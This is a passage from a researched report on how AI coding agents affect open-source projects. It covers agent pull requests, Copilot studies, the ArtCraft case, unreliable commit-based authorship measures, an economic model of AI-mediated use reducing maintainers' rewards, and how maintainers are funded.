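Raida and Hou report an average of 50.2 agent pull requests per project with up to five contributors, 5.6 per project with six to fifteen, and 6.7 per larger project. These averages can't all be right, because multiplying each by the number of projects in its group gives a total of about 30,200 pull requests, a fifth more than the study contains. The medians of one or two don't have this problem, and they suggest that a few small projects used agents heavily while most projects barely used them. Only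 25 of the 2,361 projects had more than 36 agent pull requests per participating person, the researchers' rough benchmark for a developer's output in three months.

In nearly four-fifths of the pull requests, the same person reviewed the agent's work and committed code to it. In another tenth, one person reviewed the work and nobody edited it. Pull requests involving several people were more common in larger projects, but one person working with the agent was the most common arrangement there too.

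The result may overstate how much people edited. Raida and Hou treated a commit as a person's unless its name, email or message pointed to an agent. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, found that Codex opened the most pull requests of any agent in the larger dataset Raida and Hou drew on, but was almost absent from commit records. Many Codex commits probably carry the name of the person who started the task, so some people counted as editing an agent's work may only have requested and approved it.

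The main conclusion still fits the accounts from Vercel and Balter, which each describe one person checking what agents produce. It also means that the person who asked for a change was often the only one to check it. The pattern is weak evidence of what outsiders could contribute, because the work in pull requests that insiders start with agents might never have been available to outsiders.

### What Copilot did to maintainers' work

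Two studies of GitHub's Copilot, from the years when it mainly completed lines of code, seem to conflict on how AI changes the way maintainers spend their time. In *Generative AI and the Nature of Work*, Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues (2024) studied what happened after GitHub began giving Copilot free to maintainers of leading open-source projects. GitHub ranked projects to decide who qualified, so the researchers could compare very similar maintainers just above and just below the cutoff. Maintainers with free access devoted a 12.4% larger share of their activity to coding and a 24.9% smaller share to project management. They also worked more alone and less with others.

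*AI-Assisted Programming May Decrease the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025), which came before their study of GitHub's AI reviewer, found nearly the opposite. After Copilot's introduction, open-source projects produced more code, mostly because occasional contributors produced more. The code needed more rework, which fell to the core developers, who reviewed 6.5% more code and wrote 19% less of their own.

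The extra reviewing probably doesn't fully explain that drop. With each review taking as long as before, 6.5% more reviewing would use up 19% of a developer's coding time only if they had spent about three times as long reviewing as coding (0.19 / 0.065 ≈ 2.9). Reviews probably also became harder, which fits the finding about rework, and some core developers may have moved to other projects.

The studies are compatible because they measure different things. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated what happens when a maintainer gets the tool, whereas Xu and colleagues estimated what happens when everyone can get it, including people whose code the maintainer has to check. A maintainer can save time by using the tool and still lose time checking code from other people who use it. This partly supports Ruiz and Easton, who want maintainers to use agents and strangers to stop sending code. But both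 studies concern a tool much weaker than agents, and the projects that Song and colleagues studied still gained from it overall, despite slower merging.

### ArtCraft: a small start that drew a crowd

ArtCraft's developers used agents to build open-source replacements for commercial programs such as Photoshop, Premiere Pro and Excel. *The Customer Is the Builder* reports that they created twelve applications between 30 September and 7 October 2026. The suite reached 11,760 commits and 2.6 million lines of Rust code in twelve days. At least 61% of the commits credited an AI tool.

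In those first twelve days, 876 outsiders opened pull requests on ArtCraft and 2,075 reported issues, which is evidence against the idea that a small team with agents has no use for outsiders. *Coding Agents Wrote ArtCraft's First Code Before Outsiders Took Over* (2026), a Rupture Brief Tech article drafted by an AI model, summarises a preprint in which Dominik Sobania and Martin Briesch followed the project until 13 November. Agents wrote almost all of the initial code, and then outside contributors, many of them also using agents, took over most of the work.

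The seven applications that launched first averaged about 300 commit authors each within six weeks. Sobania and Briesch compared them with the ten most-starred projects from each year between 2014 and 2020, which had taken about three years to reach 300 authors.

Part of that difference is publicity. Contributions rose slightly when ArtCraft came up on forums such as Hacker News, then went from about 500 commits and pull requests a day to about 1,500 within four days, after news sites including Ars Technica covered it. Many of the older projects may have been almost unknown in their first months. The number of contributors also doesn't show how they divided the work. Fastlane had three times as many contributors as the average ArtCraft launch application, but four people made most of its commits.

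The summary doesn't include the size of ArtCraft's core team or the number of outside pull requests the team accepted, so a few insiders may still decide what gets merged. If so, ArtCraft resembles the projects Eghbal described in 2019, in which a few people direct many contributors, except that ArtCraft's contributors arrived within weeks.

The outsiders seem to have had plenty to do. Between 30% and 40% of all commits and pull requests were bug fixes, up to twice the share that the older projects had when they started. In InfoQ's *Developer behind the AI-Built Adobe Clones* (2026), the developer concedes that the applications need much more work, and the project's roadmap listed them as 45% ready. Agents made a first version easy to produce but left a lot of finishing work. Under the small-team argument, maintainers and their agents would handle that kind of work alone.

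ArtCraft is still a weak test of the claim that context is scarce, because it copies programs that millions of people know. Anyone who has used Photoshop can spot mistakes in a copy of it, so outsiders arrived with much of the context they needed. A better test would be a project with an original design, such as tldraw, where outsiders can't learn how the software should work by using another product.

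### Why commit counts mislead

Most of the evidence on who does the work relies on the name attached to each commit. That name was never a perfect guide, and agents have made it much less reliable because many of them commit under the name of the person who started them.

Khosravani and Mockus found 850,157 commits with signs of Claude Code in records up to October 2025. Researchers who searched only for commits from Claude Code's own account would have found 28,154 of these, or 3.3%. The rest appeared under developers' names and showed the agent's involvement only in a line of the commit message. The larger count still leaves out commits where someone removed that line or turned it off.

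Zarzycki found that, among projects whose instruction files have rules for commit messages, 7.5% forbid crediting an AI tool and only 59 projects require it. Two projects that use agents equally can therefore look very different in the data. By 12 October, nearly all of the core team's contributions to ArtCraft's first seven applications carried no sign of an agent, although the team had built the applications with agents less than two weeks earlier. Sobania and Briesch could not tell from this whether the team had stopped using agents.

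Commit sizes also hint at hidden agent use. Robbes and colleagues found that the median commit they classed as human-written added 10 lines in established projects but 29 in new ones. They think it implausible that people suddenly began writing commits three times as large, and conclude that agents wrote many of them.

A truck factor calculated from such records can count people who don't know the code and miss people who do. Suppose A asks an agent for a feature, and the agent creates a file and later changes it nine times, all under A's name. A never reads the code, but B reviews every version carefully. The formula gives A a score of 3.293 + 1.098 + 9 × 0.164 = 5.87 and B no score at all. The algorithm would treat A as the only person who knows the file, when only B does. If B left, the truck factor would stay the same, although nobody would understand the file any more.

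*The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (2025) recalculates the truck factors of 24 projects under five scenarios in which AI had written some of the code and developers knew it less well. Of the 120 results, 87 differed from the project's original truck factor and 86 of those were lower, typically by two people. These simulations don't show how much knowledge real teams have lost, but they do suggest that ordinary truck factors now overstate how many people know a project's code.

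*The Substrate Collapse* (2026) goes further and argues that no recalibration can fix measures based on authorship. That seems right if commits are the only evidence. New weights could reflect that people know agent-written code less well on average, but a commit doesn't show whether its author read the code closely or not at all. Review comments would help a little, since careful reading would leave some trace there, though people can also have an AI write their comments.

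### Team size before and after agents

*Augmentation with Dilution* (Zhang, Jiang and Koziolek, 2026) compares the number of contributors to projects before and after they adopted agents, using data on 11,097 GitHub repositories from January 2023 to May 2026. Because projects adopted agents at different times, the researchers could compare each adopter's change with the change over the same months in projects that had not adopted agents. For instance, if adopters went from 20 contributors to 22 while the others went from 20 to 21, the estimated effect of agents would be one extra contributor.

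The number of human contributors did not change significantly after projects adopted coding agents, but their share of all activity fell because agents opened more pull requests. Newcomers' share of participation fell by 3.7 percentage points immediately after adoption and stayed lower. Reviews became 5.3% deeper, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as work moving from writing code to checking it.

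So far, the typical project that adopts agents has not shrunk to a small team. The fall in newcomers' share may be an early sign of shrinking, since newcomers eventually replace people who leave. But it could also mean that insiders do more with their agents while just as many newcomers arrive.

Hidden agent use makes the finding of no change less certain. Suppose agents reduced the number of contributors by 10%, but 30% of the projects in the comparison group were secretly using them too. The comparison group would shrink by 3%, so the study would measure an effect of only about 7%. Smaller effects could go undetected. Most of the projects also adopted agents recently, and the data end before the release of the models that Balter, Castro and ArtCraft used in the autumn.

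Studies of smaller groups of projects point in different directions. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) covers all 33,228 merged pull requests in vLLM and SGLang, two programs for running AI models. The number of contributors rose substantially as AI tools improved, and people wrote most of the additional comments. But both projects serve a booming industry, so they would probably have grown anyway. *The Customer Is the Builder* covers open-source alternatives to twelve commercial products. The median number of contributors was 4 in the newer projects and 167 in those created before ChatGPT. The sample is small, and the older projects have had years longer to recruit contributors.

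Counting contributors also can't show whether a project has become more dependent on a few of them. A project could keep its 50 contributors while the share of the work done by its top two rises from 40% to 80%, and Zhang and colleagues' main measure would not change. None of these studies compares truck factors, or the share of work done by the busiest few people, before and after a project adopts agents. A comparison based on commits alone would be hard to trust. Researchers could measure dependence better by recording who reviews and merges changes, and by asking each maintainer to explain a sample of recent code without an agent's help.

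## How AI-mediated use could reduce what maintainers earn

Maintainers need a reason to carry on, however many of them there are. Some have salaries, and others sell support or training to users. Many earn nothing directly but become known for their work. A few months before interviewing at the Financial Times, Learner, now a developer and journalist there, released a free tool that traces rivers downstream. Learner sees "a straight line" from the tool's success to the job.

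Coding agents may weaken these rewards. When someone asks an agent for a program, the agent chooses open-source packages, installs them and writes the code that connects them. The person may never read a package's documentation, report a bug or find out who wrote it. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) presents an economic model of the spread of this AI-mediated use, which it calls vibe coding. The paper concludes that open source could shrink even though agents make software cheaper to produce.

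### How the model works

Koren told Learner that the team started from standard models of international trade, in which firms make products of different quality and compete for customers. In the team's model, developers make free packages and compete for users.

Each user picks one package, weighing its quality against personal taste. A package's number of users is proportional to q^σ, where q is its quality and σ is how strongly users respond to quality. With σ set at 1.5, a package with twice the quality gets 2^1.5, or about 2.8, times as many users.

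The user then chooses between working with the package directly and working through an agent. If the agent makes the package ζ times as productive as direct use, the share of users who choose the agent is

v = ζ^θ / (1 + ζ^θ)

θ is how readily people switch between direct use and using an agent. When θ is 3, half of users choose an agent if it is as productive as direct use, and 70% choose one if it is a third more productive.

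Developers learn how good a package is only after paying to build it. The chance that its quality exceeds x times the minimum is x^−γ, so with γ at 3, one package in eight has more than twice the minimum quality. The developer shares the package if the total reward, at π per user, covers a fixed cost of sharing, τ. New developers keep joining until their expected reward just covers the cost of building.

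New software is also built from existing software. The researchers assume that existing packages supply a third of what goes into a new one (β = 1/3) and people's work supplies the rest. A wider choice of good packages therefore makes the next one cheaper to build, so growth leads to further growth and decline to further decline.

Suppose a million users are each worth $1 to the developer whose package they choose. With these values, half of the $1 million total covers the cost of sharing packages and the other half covers building them. If sharing a package costs $500 and building one costs $100, developers build 5,000 packages and share the best 1,000.

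### Cheaper development against lost engagement

In Koren and colleagues' model, AI-mediated use has two opposing effects, and the outcome depends on which is stronger. Agents make existing packages easier to use, which also makes new ones easier to build, because developers use packages too. But a user who works through an agent doesn't visit the project's website or see what its maintainers sell, so the maintainers lose that user's engagement.

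In the short run, developers adopt agents before other users do, so only the first effect operates. At v = 0.7, the cost of building falls by about 12%, which attracts more developers, whose packages lower the cost a little further. In the example, developers build about 5,800 packages instead of 5,000 but still share only 1,000, because users are still worth $1 million in total. The researchers connect the extra unshared projects with the AI slop that fills public repositories without attracting users.

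In the long run, users work through agents as well. Koren and colleagues assume that maintainers earn nothing from them, so the average reward per user falls to (1 − v) of its old level. The number of shared packages, which they call variety, falls in the same proportion. Entry, the number of packages that developers build, falls to

(1 − v)^(1 + β(1/σ − 1/θ)/(1 − β/γ))

of its old level. With the researchers' values the exponent is 1 + (1/3 × 1/3)/(8/9) = 1.125, so at v = 0.7 entry falls to 0.3^1.125, or 26%. The table gives the results as percentages of the level without agents. User welfare is the benefit that users get from the packages on offer.

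| | Short run, v = 0.7 | Long run, v = 0.3 | Long run, v = 0.7 | Long run, v = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packages built (entry) | 116% | 67% | 26% | 8% |
| Packages shared (variety) | 100% | 70% | 30% | 10% |
| Average quality of shared packages | 105% | 99% | 95% | 91% |
| User welfare | 105% | 87% | 64% | 42% |

In the example, the million users are now worth $300,000 in total. Half of that pays for sharing 300 packages. The other half would pay for building 1,500 at the old cost, but developers build only about 1,290 because having so few packages left to build on raises the cost by 16%. They also release a slightly larger share of what they build, which lowers average quality.

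Users end up worse off even though agents help them. At v = 0.7, being able to work through an agent makes each package about 1.49 times as useful on average. Slightly lower quality multiplies this by 0.95, and having 30% as many packages to choose from multiplies it by 0.45, so users get about 0.64 times their original benefit.

Developers can't tell in advance which packages will be excellent, so fewer attempts mean fewer excellent packages. In the model, entry and the number of excellent packages both fall to 26% of their original levels. 404 Media's *Vibe Coding Is Killing Open Source Software, Researchers Argue* quotes a similar worry about who would produce "the next Linux" if the maintainers of small projects gave up.

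### How much of the income has to survive

Koren and colleagues also work out how far the reward per user can fall before developers build fewer packages than they did without agents. The reward must stay above (1 − v)^ω of its old level, where

ω = (1/θ) / (1/β + 1/σ − 1/γ)

With the paper's values, ω is 0.1, so at v = 0.7 the reward can fall by at most 11%, to 0.3^0.1 ≈ 89% of its original level. The limit is this low because cheaper building is all that makes up for lower income, and agents cut the cost of building by only about 12%.

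Some income, such as a foundation grant or a company's annual licence, doesn't depend on how people use the software. If α is the share of income that comes from such sources, v is the share of users who are AI-mediated, and those users bring in nothing, the reward per user falls by (1 − α)v. When v is 0.7, α must be at least 84% to keep the fall to 11%. The researchers judge that funding from companies and foundations is well below this in many parts of open source.

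This standard is demanding because it requires entry to stay where it was. Users could be just as well off with fewer new packages, since agents make each one more useful. The model's equations imply that users lose nothing until the reward falls below (1 − v)^(σ/θ) of its old level. At v = 0.7, that threshold is 0.3^0.5, or 55%, so about 35% of income would have to be independent of use. A project that already gets a third of its income from grants is close to that share but far below the 84% the stricter standard requires.

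The researchers do have a reason to want more entry, because in their model developers build too few packages even without agents. This happens because developers receive only a small part of the value they create. The researchers estimate that development costs about 0.1% of what users gain. Stopping at the point where users are no worse off would therefore leave open source further below its best size.

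### Tailwind, Stack Overflow and six coding models

The clearest case of lost engagement is Tailwind CSS, a free toolkit for styling web pages. The company behind it sells ready-made page components and templates, which people usually discover through the documentation. In January 2026 someone proposed a version of that documentation designed for AI models. Adam Wathan, Tailwind's creator, replied that traffic to the documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80%, although Tailwind was more popular than ever. The company had just laid off three-quarters of its engineering team.

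Tailwind fits the model's main mechanism, because its use grew while the engagement that paid for it shrank. But its income fell by 80%, while its documentation traffic fell by only 40%. Taken at face value, these figures mean that each visit brought in a third as much money as before (0.2/0.6). One likely reason is that an agent can now write a page component on request, so fewer visitors need to buy one. That would be software becoming a commodity, which is a different problem from lost engagement. Paying Tailwind each time an agent uses it would make up for the missing visits but wouldn't make its templates worth buying again.

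Josh Comeau, who sells web-development courses, told Learner that enrolments in his 2026 course were a third of those at earlier launches, and that other course-makers had seen similar declines. Many open-source maintainers also rely on income from people who want to learn.

Stack Overflow, a site where programmers ask each other questions, shows how far public engagement can fall. According to *The Customer Is the Builder*, new questions peaked at 207,000 a month in March 2014 and numbered 986 in September 2026. The monthly total was still above 100,000 just before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Learner reports that the share of questions that get a response has halved from around 80%.

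The decline in Stack Overflow questions began years before ChatGPT, so AI can't explain all of it. A 2024 study by del Rio-Chanona and others, which *The Customer Is the Builder* cites, found a further drop after ChatGPT's release compared with similar forums, which suggests that AI sped up the decline. The questions brought some maintainers attention but were never a source of income. The site's history is therefore better evidence that programmers will stop visiting a useful public resource than that maintainers lose money when they do.

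A later version of the study added experiments with six coding models. According to Learner, packages that the models often recommended had large increases in downloads but no matching increase in the engagement that usually sustains maintainers. This supports the assumption that AI-mediated users bring maintainers little reward, though some of the extra downloads may come from agents' automated tests rather than new users.

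The model's long-run results depend on direct engagement falling, and the experiments don't show that it did. The model assumes a fixed number of users, so everyone who switches to an agent is a direct user lost. But agents also let people build software who couldn't before. Suppose a package has 100 direct users and agents bring 233 people who wouldn't have used it otherwise. AI-mediated use is then 70% of the total, but the maintainer still has all 100 direct users and earns as much as before. Tailwind's falling traffic shows that some projects lose direct users, but the size of the loss across open source is unknown.

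### Do maintainers' rewards depend on engagement?

Some developers reject the model's starting point because they know of hardly any open-source software that earns money from direct engagement. They say most of it earns nothing and the rest depends mainly on companies, support contracts and grants. Koren and colleagues define engagement more broadly, to include reputation and job opportunities. Koren told Learner that there may be little money involved but every developer wants a popular package, and asked, "why should I write something that is only used by machines?"

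Bleasel describes three kinds of people who open-source their code: those who want to build a company or a product, those who want to look like contributors, and those who want to make other developers' lives easier and expect nothing back. The model fits people who want to look like contributors well, since they need an audience, but it fits the last group badly, since they have no reward to lose. Still, Balter's long absence from his WordPress plugin suggests that even volunteers stop when the work becomes too tedious.

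How AI-mediated use affects a company's income depends on what the company sells. Agents bring paying customers to Supabase's database hosting, but they took away the visitors who used to buy from Tailwind. Curl is a different case because few of the people who use it ever knew it existed. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that AI may affect software used mainly inside other programs differently from software that people choose by name, but in their model, packages differ only in quality.

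Slashdot's *How Will AI Affect Open Source Development?* (2026) links to November research by the Linux Foundation in which 72% of commercial open-source companies said AI had been good for them on balance. They ranked brand and trust, not code, as their main competitive strength. A figure this high would be surprising if most such companies had lost income as Tailwind did. But the respondents all run businesses that still exist, and their answers include benefits other than income, such as faster coding. Their answers are also weak evidence about volunteers, whose main reward is often recognition.

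AI may also hurt a maintainer's reputation by influencing which packages people use, an effect the model leaves out. In the model, users choose a package themselves and only then decide whether to work through an agent. Hackaday argues that with AI the choice of library is no longer organic, because AI models favour whatever was common in their training data. If so, a new package could be better than an established one and still get few users, which would discourage new projects even if maintainers earned as much from agents as from people. Established packages would benefit.

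### What happens if costs or parameters change

The researchers took most of their values from other settings. They set σ using a study of how the variety of video games affected demand for consoles, and θ using experiments on how much AI assistants speed up coding. β comes from estimates for whole industries. Raising β from 1/3 to 2/3, which they also test, would lower entry from 26% to 21% and welfare from 64% to 60% at v = 0.7.

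σ matters much more to users. Koren and colleagues think open-source packages are harder to substitute for one another than video games, so the true value may be lower than 1.5. At σ = 1.2, welfare would fall to about 50%. If agents instead made packages nearly interchangeable, as the commodity argument claims, σ would be higher. At σ = 2.5, welfare would fall only to 92%, because users would hardly miss the packages that disappeared. (Both calculations keep γ at twice σ, the ratio the researchers estimated from GitHub stars.) People who think software is becoming a commodity therefore have less reason to worry about this model's losses than people who think each project is distinctive.

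Variety falls to 30% at v = 0.7 whatever the values of σ, θ and β, because it depends only on the reward per user and the cost of sharing. The result therefore depends mainly on the assumption that reward falls in proportion to AI-mediated use. Nobody has measured v for packages either. The paper cites an estimate that AI wrote 29% of Python functions, and a statement by Anthropic's chief executive that Claude wrote 70–90% of the company's code. Both figures measure how much code AI writes, but a developer can let an agent write code and still read the documentation, join the community and pay for support.

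The cost of sharing could matter as much as the reward. Koren and colleagues hold that cost fixed, but Balter's experience suggests that agents can greatly reduce the work of maintaining a project, and he says the same happened on his other projects. If the cost also fell by 70%, entry would still fall to 30% of its old level, but in the model variety and user welfare would stay the same. Balter also found the work fun again once agents took over the chores, and enjoyment is a reward that doesn't depend on how anyone uses the plugin.

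The pull requests sent to Lamb and the security reports sent to Stenberg, however, show that publishing popular software can take more work now that strangers have agents. A 70% fall in the cost of sharing is plausible for a little-known plugin but much less so for DataFusion or curl.

The model also holds labour costs fixed and counts only the savings from making existing packages easier to use. If agents cut labour costs too, developers would build more. At v = 0.7, labour costs would have to fall by about 84% to bring entry back to its old level, which means that developers would have to do six times as much per hour. The measured gains in finished software are far smaller. Even such a large fall would leave variety at 30%, because the model assumes that cheaper building does not reduce the cost of sharing.

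So far, developers are publishing more packages. *The Customer Is the Builder* reports that the number of new projects on PyPI, the main library of Python packages, grew by 26% a year before ChatGPT, 1% a year between its release and January 2025, and 23% a year after coding agents appeared in February 2025. On crates.io, the Rust equivalent, the rates over the same periods were 39%, 19% and 123%. Growth still picked up when the researchers excluded some short-lived packages, for example by requiring a second release.

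The short-run case predicts more building but no more sharing, so it explains only part of this growth. A drop in the effort needed to share packages would explain the rest, though spam and changes in the registries' rules could have contributed. The figures don't test the long-run prediction, since maintainers may take years to give up. They also count new packages, while variety in the model means the number of packages developers find worth sharing. Counting how many packages still receive fixes two or three years after release would be a better test.

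### Paying maintainers when agents use their work

Koren and colleagues propose that AI companies share subscription revenue with maintainers according to how much agents use each package, as Spotify pays musicians for streams. Coding assistants already have data on which packages they import, and AI companies already meter usage closely for billing. The researchers think collecting audited data would be cheap and the main obstacle is getting the companies to cooperate. They also suggest grants, corporate sponsorship, government funding and services sold directly to developers.

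The payments would have to be large to achieve what the researchers want. If all of a project's income depended on use and 70% of its users worked through agents, each of those users would have to bring in 84% as much as a direct user to keep entry at its old level. About 35% would be enough to leave users no worse off. For a project like Tailwind, which earned its money from a minority of visitors who bought something, applying even the lower figure would require estimating how much an average visitor had brought in.

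Open-source licences let AI companies use the code without paying, so a scheme to pay maintainers by use would need the companies to agree or governments to require it. A company that joined alone would bear a cost its competitors avoided. Charging for each import would also give AI companies a reason to have agents generate small functions instead of using existing libraries. Some people would be tempted to inflate usage counts to earn more.

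Dividing the money between packages would also be difficult. Learner reports that the Financial Times app depends on more than 2,000 packages. An agent building a similar app would choose only some of these by name, and the rest would come in as their dependencies. Paying only for the named packages would miss much of the software that everything else relies on, while paying equally for all of them could reward developers for splitting their work into smaller packages.

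The scheme would also need a rule for dividing money within a project, which the model doesn't provide because each package has a single decision-maker. Koren and colleagues say that larger teams would soften the losses only slightly, but they don't model how a team forms or shares its income, so their model can't show whether lower income would push open source towards small expert teams. A fall in reward could make a project with five maintainers close, or leave one of them running it with agents. If payments went only to people with the right to merge changes, outside contributors would still depend on recognition, and maintainers would have a new reason to keep the team small.

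## Who pays for open-source work

In Koren and colleagues' model, open source keeps its size only if a large enough share of maintainers' income doesn't depend on direct use of their packages. A good deal of support already meets that condition, but most of it reaches projects as employees' working hours rather than money.

### Employers who let staff contribute

Boysel, Nagle and colleagues (2024), in the *2024 Open Source Software Funding Report*, estimated that organisations contribute about $7.7 billion a year to open source. The researchers, from GitHub, the Linux Foundation and three universities, received 501 responses to a survey between June and October 2024. They could put a value on 159 of these, which came to $1.7 billion a year, 86% of it as employees' paid time. They valued that time as

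open-source employees × share of their time × 1,920 hours a year × $45 an hour

At this rate, one full-time developer costs $86,400 a year. An organisation with eight employees who spend half their time on open source contributes the equivalent of four full-time developers, or $345,600 a year, which was also the median answer.

One respondent accounted for $622 million of labour, which is 43% of all the labour in the survey and equals 7,200 full-time developers. Scaling the survey's total up to all contributing organisations would have given $225 billion, about what US employers pay all their software developers. So the researchers instead matched a year of commits to public GitHub projects to employers by email address, and found 21,399 organisations with at least five commits. They then simulated a population of that size by drawing survey answers at random, weighted so that small and large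 contributors appeared in the same proportions as on GitHub. They assumed that only one organisation in ten also gives money.

Varying the wage and the number of organisations gives a range of $2.9 billion to $10.1 billion, but the uncertainty is probably larger. When 47 respondents estimated their employees' hours directly, the average value was about $194,000. The headcount formula gave an average of $12.9 million among 112 respondents, or $7.4 million without the largest one. Some of that gap may be because big organisations can't easily count hours. The data also predate coding agents, which may have changed how much an employee contributes in an hour.

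Employers mostly pay for what they need themselves. Organisations most often said they contribute code to projects they manage (38% of answers), followed by software their own products depend on (34%). Bug reports, features and general maintenance were about equally common kinds of contribution (18–19% each), while security audits made up only 6%.

Respondents also gave $239 million in cash. Contractors received the largest share and individual maintainers the smallest, at 4%, according to TechRadar's *Open source software is now a multi-billion dollar industry*. One respondent, whose organisation has created several popular tools, told Boysel and colleagues that funders like to pay for new features but not for closing issues and basic maintenance.

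### Companies built on a project

The $7.7 billion includes spending by companies whose main business is an open-source project. Most respondents spent either under 10% or over 90% of their budget on open source, and smaller firms were much more likely to employ people who work only on open source. Companies built around a project can pay for upkeep and reviewing because they need the whole project to work. The risk is that the project's maintainers depend on one firm's sales, as the layoffs at Tailwind showed.

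### Donations and sponsorships

People and companies have paid developers more than $100 million through GitHub Sponsors since 2019. GitHub's *$100 million for open source* reports more than 280,000 sponsors and over 70,000 recipients. The first $10 million took nearly two years, while the latest took five months, a pace of about $24 million a year. Companies provided nearly 40% of the money in 2022, and their average sponsorship was worth almost 15 times an individual's.

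Sponsors generally let recipients choose what to work on. The developer Caleb Porzio says sponsorships allowed him to leave his job and work on his projects full time. The prospect of money may also encourage developers. *Incentivizing Innovation in Open Source* studied about 100,000 GitHub users and found that developers who joined the sponsorship programme increased their output, although joining alone didn't bring them any money. The finding doesn't show how they behaved once sponsors began to pay.

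Some companies spread their donations across all the open-source software they use. Linuxiac's *Sentry Pledges $1 Million to Open Source Maintainers* (2026) breaks down this year's giving by Sentry, which makes error-tracking software. Sentry paid $495,000 through thanks.dev, a service that identifies the packages a company depends on and divides money among their maintainers. It gave $305,000 to foundations and similar organisations, and $200,000 to important packages and individual projects. Sentry also started the Open Source Pledge, whose member companies have paid maintainers almost $7 million since 2024, according to the Pledge's *Welcoming the Open Source Endowment*.

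#### What sponsorship pays for at ESLint

ESLint publishes full accounts, which show what a successful project can raise. In its review of 2025, ESLint (2026) reports that weekly downloads rose 65% during the year to 70.7 million. Income rose only 9%, to $204,452, or about $69 per million downloads. Four companies (Automattic, Airbnb, Meta and AG Grid) gave $88,000, or 43% of the total.

ESLint spent $262,150, more than it took in, and covered the difference from its reserves, as it had in 2024. Of that, $170,966 went to maintenance and development, enough for about two full-time developers at $45 an hour. The project also spent $13,642 on health insurance and gave $16,500 to other projects it depends on.

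Website advertising, the income most directly tied to visitors, brought in less than 2% of ESLint's income, so ESLint is better protected than Tailwind if agents keep users away from its website. But more use of ESLint hardly increases its income.

### Foundations

In 2024 the Linux Foundation had an income of $292 million, while the Apache Software Foundation had $2.4 million, according to Zorz (2026) in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*. Only part of that money reaches maintainers. Robertson (2026) found in *What does open source sponsorship buy* that a corporate donation buys a board seat in one project and a logo in another.

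Grants to maintainers are often small. The GraphQL Foundation awarded a total of $18,000 to three projects related to GraphQL, a language for requesting data from servers (*Announcing the H1 2026 Grants*, 2026). Of that, $10,000 was for GraphiQL 6, a new version of a tool for writing such requests. The Rust Foundation (2026) has set aside $350,000 to pay maintainers for the upkeep of critical infrastructure for the Rust programming language.

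Open-source projects in science have richer donors. The charitable funders Biohub and Wellcome put $20 million into a new Open Source for Science Fund (Barclay, 2026, *Announcing the Open Source for Science Fund*). *Meet Our Inaugural Cohort* (Open Source for Science Fund, 2026), published on 30 November, lists 18 life-science projects that will share $10.1 million over two years to support existing software and add capabilities for AI-driven research.

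The Open Source Endowment, founded in 2025, aims to provide lasting funding by investing donations permanently and spending about 5% of the fund each year. The Daily Perspective's *Silicon Valley's Open Wallet for Open Source* (2026) reported in March that the endowment had raised over $750,000 and hoped to reach $100 million within seven years. The endowment's *Our Mission* page now gives the fund's size as $777,000, so it has barely grown since its launch, though donated company shares could add to it later. At its current size, the fund can spend about $39,000 a year, less than half the cost of one developer. At $100 million, it could spend $5 million a year.

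### Governments

Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency pays for the upkeep and security of software that much of the economy relies on. It invested over €23 million in 60 projects between 2022 and 2024, according to GitHub's *We need a European Sovereign Tech Fund*. A coalition wants the European Union to create a similar fund, and OpenForum Europe's *EU Sovereign Tech Fund Public Support Letter v5* (2026) asks for at least €350 million over seven years.

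The EU's open-source strategy of June 2026 mentions a larger sum, €2 billion over seven years. *Europe turns to Open Source for independence* notes that the strategy isn't a law, and compares the €2 billion with the €264 billion that Europeans spend each year, mostly on proprietary American IT. The strategy is part of a wider plan to reduce dependence on American IT, so maintainers of existing projects may receive only some of the money. Existing EU grants also fund varied work. The 67 projects that won funding in June through the Dutch foundation NLnet range from open hardware to applications, according to APC's *67 open technology projects awarded NGI grants*.

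### New money from AI companies

Anthropic, AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI together gave $12.5 million for open-source security in March 2026. The Linux Foundation (2026) said two of its security programmes, Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), would manage the grants. The Daily Perspective (2026) calculated that this was about 16 cents for every $100,000 of the donors' combined market value. It also cited experts who want usage fees or formal support contracts to replace charity.

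The companies' market value shows what they could afford, but the grant is better compared with the work maintainers need to do. By November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to 680 open-source projects. If all $12.5 million went towards fixing them, it would pay for about 55 hours of work on each finding at $45 an hour, which should be plenty for most. Divided among the projects, it would be about $18,400 each, or ten weeks of one developer's time. The grant could therefore clear one company's backlog of findings but couldn't pay anyone to keep dealing with new ones.

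GitHub has added $5.5 million in funding and credits for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to its Secure Open Source Fund, according to a summary on the developer site daily.dev. Projects in earlier rounds registered 191 new vulnerabilities and dealt with more than 600 leaked passwords and keys. GitHub also gives over 280,000 maintainers free access to its core platform and security tools. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* quotes Stenberg explaining that Anthropic offered open-source projects its latest model through the Linux Foundation as part of Project Glasswing.

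Nearly all of this support is for security, and little of it goes to reviewing ordinary changes and answering users, which take up much of Lamb's time. Free models and credits reduce a maintainer's costs, but only while the donor keeps providing them.

Some new money also has to pay for infrastructure. Package registries, the sites that distribute libraries, have growing bills because automated tools download so much. Sentry cites a Python Software Foundation report that the foundation's spending on AWS hosting was about 69% higher than in July of the previous year. Several firms have pledged more support for registries, but Woollacott (2026), in *Firms pledge increased financial support for public package registries*, reports that OpenSSF considers current funding models inadequate.

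### How much reaches the average maintainer

The Daily Perspective repeats survey figures that 60% of maintainers are unpaid and that only 26% of those who earn anything make more than $1,000 a year, so about one maintainer in ten earns more than that (0.4 × 0.26 = 0.104). The article appeared in March 2026, too early for the figures to reflect most of this year's new money. They also depend on who answered and who counts as a maintainer, since someone with an abandoned package and someone running a large project both qualify.

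The table divides several funders' money by the number of recipients and shows how much work the result would buy at $45 an hour.

| Funder | Recipients | Average for each | Work it would pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Sponsors, at its recent pace | 70,000 people and organisations | $340 a year | 8 hours a year |
| GraphQL Foundation, one round | 3 projects | $6,000 | 3 weeks |
| Sovereign Tech Agency, 2022–2024 | 60 projects | €190,000 a year | at least 2 full-time developers |
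| Open Source for Science Fund | 18 projects | $280,000 a year | 3 full-time developers |

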